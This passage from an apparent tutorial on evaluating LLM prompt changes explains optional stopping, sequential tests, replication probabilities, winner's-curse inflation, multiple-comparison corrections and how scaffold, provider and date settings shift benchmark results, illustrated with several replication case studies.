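If the two versions were equally good, 5% of first comparisons would still be significant. If we then added an equal number of runs and tested the combined sample, about a third of those false results would remain significant, which is about 1.7% of all comparisons. If we instead tested a fresh sample on its own, only 2.5% of the false results would be significant again in the same direction, which is about 0.13% of all comparisons.

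A top-up is still the better choice when the developer only wants a precise estimate and would have made the extra runs whatever the first round showed. The pooled gap then uses all the data, and the first round's results did not affect which data the developer collected.

### Looking twice

The risk of a false alarm grows if the developer would accept a significant result at either stage. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated that repeated testing at the 0.05 level gives a false-alarm rate of 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. A developer who checks the p-value after every ten runs, up to 100, is taking ten looks. Testing only once, after all 100 runs, keeps the rate at 5%.

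Pocock (1977), in *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials*, proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look. With two looks, a threshold of 0.0294 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) instead proposed a very strict threshold at the first look, about 0.005, and a looser one at the second, about 0.048.

Under Pocock's plan, the developer would have stopped after 50 runs, because the z-test's unrounded p-value of 0.0291 is just below the threshold. Under O'Brien and Fleming's plan, the result would not have been significant at 50 runs, but the pooled p-value of 0.044 would have been significant at 100. If the developer had ignored the first look and applied Pocock's threshold to the pooled result, it would not have been significant. Any of these plans is valid if the developer picks it before the first run. If nobody planned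 a second look, the safest course is to treat the first 50 runs as exploratory and test only the new ones.

### The chance that a fresh run agrees

*A comment on replication, p-values and evidence* (Goodman, 1992) showed that a significant result is less likely to be significant again than many people assume. If the true effect equals the observed one, a second study of the same size has only a 50% chance of reaching significance when the first gave p = 0.05, and a 73% chance when it gave p = 0.01. These chances are the power calculated in section 6. Allowing for uncertainty about the true effect lowers the 73% to 66%.

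The same reasoning gives the chance that fresh runs will confirm version B's advantage:

| True gap in pass rates | 50 fresh runs per version | 100 fresh runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points, as observed | 60% | 88% |
| Uncertain, centred on 20 points | 56% | 75% |
| 10 points (70% and 80%) | 21% | 37% |
| 10 points (60% and 70%) | 18% | 32% |

The second row is the fairest forecast if the developer has no other information, because it treats the true gap as unknown and accounts for the uncertainty remaining after the first 50 runs.

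A significant result in a confirmation at 100 runs is strong evidence of an improvement. It is about 35 times as likely if the true gap is 20 points as if there is no gap, and about 13 times as likely if the gap is ten points (60% and 70%). A non-significant result is eight times as likely if there is no gap as if the gap is 20 points, so it is good evidence against a gap that large. But it is only 1.4 times as likely with no gap as with a ten-point gap, so it is weak evidence against a smaller improvement.

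### Why the first gap is probably too large

Significant results from small tests tend to exaggerate the true gap (section 6). Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating the size of this exaggeration and how often a significant result points in the wrong direction. Suppose the true pass rates are 60% and 70%. With 50 runs of each version, only about 18% of comparisons are significant, and their observed gaps average about 24 points, more than double the true gap. If the true gap is five points, the observed gaps in significant results still average about 23 points, and roughly one in 12 of these results favours the worse version.

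The developer's 20 points could therefore easily have come from a true gap of ten.

Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect, even without a significance test. If ten new prompts all have a true pass rate of 70%, the best of them will pass about 80% of its 50 runs on average, which matches version B's score. In a fresh test, the winner would pass 70% on average. After a top-up of 50 more runs, the pooled rate would average about 75%, because pooling only halves the 10-point excess due to luck.

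Rankings are unstable for the same reason. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) resampled its own data to check which models it had ranked least and most reproducible. The least reproducible model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the most reproducible one kept its rank in only 68%. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle-physics software, repeated its evaluation five times on ten locally run systems. The repeats supported its main finding about interface design, but not rankings between systems only one or two passes apart.

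One remedy is to correct the p-values. With ten new prompts, each compared with version A, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by ten, so a difference needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If version B was the best of ten, its p-value of 0.029 fails at the first step because it is above 0.005.

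A confirmation run avoids this penalty. The developer uses the first round only to pick a candidate, then tests that one candidate against version A on fresh data at the ordinary 0.05 level. Version A needs fresh runs too. B may have looked worth confirming partly because A scored low by chance in the first round, and reusing that score would bias the second test toward B.

Corrections and fresh data protect against false findings, but neither makes the original 20-point improvement reliable. The developer should estimate the improvement from the confirmation run.

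### What the same setup leaves untested

A confirmation run repeats every systematic error in the first comparison. If the judge mistakes version B's confident tone for success, it will make that mistake in the next 100 runs as well, and the p-value will shrink. More runs of the same few task prompts have a similar limit (section 7). Other kinds of repeat can rule out other explanations:

| What changes | Explanation that the repeat can test |
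|---|---|
| Only the runs | The gap was luck |
| The task prompts | Version B suits the particular prompts in the first test |
| The judge | The judge favours version B's style |
| The date or the provider | A fault or setting at one host affected the versions differently |
| The scaffold and test software | Version B works only with one set of tools |
| The model | The gap is peculiar to one model version |
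| The team | The result depends on an error or an unwritten choice |

The table lists repeats roughly from closest to most distant, but making a change lower in the table doesn't mean the changes above it have been made too. For example, a second team that reuses the first team's prompts and judge will reproduce the faults in both.

Some of these conditions can move a score by more than the 20 points in question. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompt wording and temperature mattered less on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where one model's scores ranged from 74% to 80% but the differences were not statistically significant.

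The company that hosts the model can matter most. Epoch AI sent the same GPQA-Diamond questions to the open model GLM-4.6 through different providers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which describes Epoch AI's chart, accuracy was around 80% through the best of 15 providers and below 40% through the worst. Many of the lost points came from rate limits and answers the provider cut short. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as wrong if it still failed. It doesn't use that rule for its published scores, so the range overstates the provider's effect for an evaluator who resolves such errors before scoring.

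These figures all describe one model's score, but the developer wants to know the gap between two versions. A provider that cuts off long answers will lower both pass rates, and the gap may remain. But if the new system prompt makes the agent write longer answers, the cutoff will lower version B's pass rate more and could reverse the result. Trying a second provider is most useful when the versions differ in something that providers handle differently, such as answer length or tool calls.

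### The same test on another day

A developer who repeats the test next week may change the input without knowing it. Many open models come with a chat template, the code that turns a request into the text the model receives, and some templates insert the current date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models on four benchmarks, varying only the date, with no randomness in the answers. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. None of the 11 evaluation tools they audited fixes the date by default.

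Between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched, but most of the switches cancelled out, so accuracy changed by only about 2.3 points. That change is small compared with the standard error of a 100-run pass rate. Harm tests may be more sensitive, since changing the date made 15–32% of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) fail on one small Llama model. *Dating the Model* (2026) also found a modest effect on accuracy. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a general-knowledge test, changing the date had a larger effect than changing the processor or numerical precision, and about the same effect as rewording the system instruction.

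The outputs of hosted models vary even when the request is identical. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days, each asking a model to rank ten candidate solutions. Two rounds on the same day gave identical rankings for a median of 80.5% of requests, compared with 80.0% for two rounds on different days. Five more days of testing gave almost the same figures. Across four providers, same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

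Waiting a day therefore added almost nothing to the variation within one afternoon. But matching all ten places is a strict standard. The top-ranked candidate matched about 95% of the time, so a pass rate would probably vary much less.

Daily benchmarks can make ordinary randomness look like a change in the model. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about 105 pass/fail tests over two weeks in August 2026, daily for most models. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on the 23rd and 26th. The two models averaged 73% and 72%, about one test apart, so they would often swap places by chance, though Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that such fluctuations may reflect models improving and degrading after release. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they took only the 35 text-based tests, so each result moved their scores more.

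A difference between days can also come from the test itself. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots' ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The test presented its items in a new random order each day, which probably explains the difference.

Hosted models do sometimes change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months by recording the probabilities that each assigned to its first word or word fragment. At six of the ten providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per hosted model per year, though they had no independent record of what the providers had altered. In a separate case, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites a public changelog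 showing that Together AI redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

The developer should therefore alternate runs of versions A and B in the same period, and record the date and exact model name. Comparing version B's results from October with version A's from July would mix the effect of the prompt with the effects of everything else that changed. Adding runs to an earlier batch has the same weakness if the model changes between rounds, because the pooled rate then mixes results from two systems.

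### A reproduction with seven changes

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, tried to reproduce a finding by Zhao about the reasoning that models write before an answer. Zhao proposed stopping the model after each reasoning step, letting it finish five times from that point, and measuring how much the five final answers disagreed. This measure, entropy, is zero when all five answers match. Zhao reported that models were right more often when entropy fell at every step than when it rose at some point. The total size of the fall did not predict correctness.

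In Zhao's first test, on 300 school arithmetic problems, the two kinds of reasoning differed in accuracy by 21.9 points (p = 0.0005). Repeating the test with three other random seeds, which change the model's random choices, gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points. On the full set of 1,319 problems the gap was 11.5 points, about half the first estimate, even though the first test's p-value was far below the usual threshold.

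Before any confirmatory run, Cochran publicly registered five hypotheses and a success criterion for each one that made a prediction. He then tested four models on the complete arithmetic set and on MATH-500. His procedure differed from Zhao's in seven ways, including the temperature and the rule for dividing reasoning into steps. With the model that Zhao had used, the gaps were:

| Problems | Zhao, full set | Cochran, with 95% interval |
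|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 11.5 points | 9.6 points (5.6 to 13.8) |
| MATH-500 | 33.3 points | 27.5 points (16.6 to 38.5) |

An exact copy of Zhao's procedure could have produced the same result because it had the same flaw. The two studies differed in seven ways and still agreed, so a shared flaw in the parts that changed is a less likely explanation.

The second half of Zhao's claim replicated in the only setting where Zhao had tested it, the arithmetic problems with Zhao's own model. The correlation there was −0.02, compared with −0.06 in the original. The claim failed when Cochran extended it to other settings. The registered criterion for "does not predict correctness" was a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10, and only two of the eight combinations of model and problem set met it. On MATH-500, Zhao's model gave a correlation of 0.41.

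Counting successes can also mislead, as one of the eight combinations shows. For a model trained to produce long reasoning, entropy fell at every step in only three of 500 solutions. The interval for the accuracy gap ran from −26 to +78 points, so this combination is neither a success nor a failure.

Preregistration did not prevent mistakes in the method. Models were instructed to put each step on its own line, but the software looked for a blank line between steps. This excluded 14% of one model's arithmetic problems. Cochran had also registered Holm's correction and then left it out of the original analysis. Applying it later did not change any verdict. Readers could see the omission because the plan was public.

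### One evaluation, two verdicts

A change of setup can also make a finding disappear. In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, Joshi (2026) retested his earlier result about a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. On each turn, the model gives the probability that each of its opponent's pieces holds that role. Joshi compares the squared error of these probabilities with that of a uniform guess across all the pieces. A positive score means the model did worse than the uniform guess, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did in the earlier study.

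A rule fixed in advance labelled each result "replicates" if the 95% interval was entirely above zero, "contradicts" if it was entirely below, and "unresolved" if it included zero.

| Setup for the same model | Games | Score, with 95% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old setup, fresh games | 100 | 0.053 (0.033 to 0.071) | Replicates |
| Rebuilt setup, same day | 100 | 0.010 (−0.004 to 0.023) | Unresolved |
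| Rebuilt setup, another period | 150 | 0.024 (0.011 to 0.036) | Replicates |

The first two rows differ by 0.043, with an interval of 0.018 to 0.067, so the setup clearly mattered. But Joshi had changed six things at once, including the connection to the model, its thinking setting and whether the model chose a move and stated its probabilities in one request or two, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible. He also ran the two setups one after the other instead of alternating them. He scored only responses in a valid format, so the scored turns differed somewhat between setups.

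The last two rows use the same rebuilt setup and have different labels, but their scores are compatible. If the two results are treated as independent, their difference of 0.014 has a p-value of about 0.14. Someone who read only the labels might conclude that the model had changed between the two periods. An evaluator has to test the difference between two results to decide whether they disagree, because one can be significant and the other not even when the difference is well within what chance would produce.

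Under the rebuilt setup, the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash scored −0.013, better than guessing. Joshi therefore separates three questions: whether the finding recurs in fresh data under the old setup (replication), how much the result depends on the setup (measurement sensitivity), and whether the finding still holds for later models (persistence). The finding did recur in fresh data, but it did not hold for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two Gemini models also belong to different product tiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a newer version.

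The two studies suggest that a developer learns a lot from one experiment that changes several conditions together if the finding holds, as Zhao's main result did. Otherwise, the developer has to restore the conditions one at a time to find the cause.

### When has a repeat succeeded?

Suppose the developer makes 100 fresh runs of each version, and version A passes 66 and version B 76. The gap is ten points, with an interval of −2.6 to 22.2. Four common criteria give different answers:

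| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Significant again in the same direction | p = 0.12 | Fails |
| Compatible with the first gap | The gaps differ by 10 points, p = 0.36 | Succeeds |
| Small telescopes | Not significantly below 14 points | No failure shown |
| Pooled estimate | 13.3 points (3.0 to 23.3), p = 0.011 | Succeeds |

Requiring significance again is easy to understand, but a repeat can then fail only because it has too few runs. If the true gap is ten points, about two in three confirmations at 100 runs would fail. Requiring compatibility with the original result, by contrast, is easier to pass when the second test has less data. With 50 new runs of each version, even an observed gap of zero would be compatible with the original 20-point gap.

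*Small Telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) asks whether the first study was large enough to detect an effect as large as the one the second study found. Its benchmark is the effect that the first study had a 33% chance of detecting, which is a gap of about 14 points with 50 runs per version and pass rates near 70%. The repeat counts against the first study if its gap is significantly smaller than 14 points, which at 100 runs means an observed gap of less than about 3.5 points.

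He recommends 2.5 times as many observations as the first study, or 125 runs per version here. If there is no true gap, a repeat of that size has about an 80% chance of showing the failure, compared with about 70% at 100 runs. Such a failure would not prove that the two versions are equal, because a real gap of four points could still exist. It would mean that the first 50 runs were weak evidence for that gap.

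The pooled estimate is the most precise of the four but also the most vulnerable to a biased first round. If the developer chose version B because it scored best among several candidates, a third of the pooled data is biased in B's favor.

The interval from the fresh runs is the best guide for choosing between the prompts. If a switch needs a gain of at least five points, an interval of −2.6 to 22.2 points doesn't settle whether to switch. The small-telescopes criterion is more useful for judging whether the original evidence for someone else's published claim was adequate.

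### One large run or several varied ones?

With a larger budget, the developer could make 500 runs of each version in one setup, or 100 in each of five setups with different scaffolds and providers. Suppose the true gap varies between setups with a standard deviation of τ. If N is the total number of runs per version, K the number of setups and p the typical pass rate, the variance of the estimated average gap is about

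τ²/K + 2p(1 − p)/N.

*InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), which proposes spreading evaluations over many independent computers, divides the variance of a benchmark score in the same way. More runs in one setup reduce only the second term, so they cannot bring the standard error of the estimated average gap below τ. With pass rates near 70% and τ = 5 points, that standard error is 5.8 points for 500 runs in one setup and 3.7 points for five setups of 100 runs.

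If the developer cares only about the setup that customers will use, a preregistered run of 500 is a better use of the money than five smaller tests. The large run estimates the gap in that setup with a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with about 6.5 points for one of the smaller tests.

Several small tests are also easy to misreport. Even if the true gap is 20 points in every setup, all five tests will be significant only about 53% of the time. If the gap is 10 points (60% and 70%), any single test will probably fall short of significance, but there is about an 85% chance that at least one will reach it. Supporters and critics of the new prompt could then each cite only the results that suit them. The developer should register all five tests together, with the average gap as the main result, and report each setup's gap and interval beside it.

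Five setups give only a rough idea of how much the gap varies. If the gap seems to vanish under one provider, the developer should first test whether that provider's gap differs from the rest, then rerun both versions under that provider, keeping everything else fixed.
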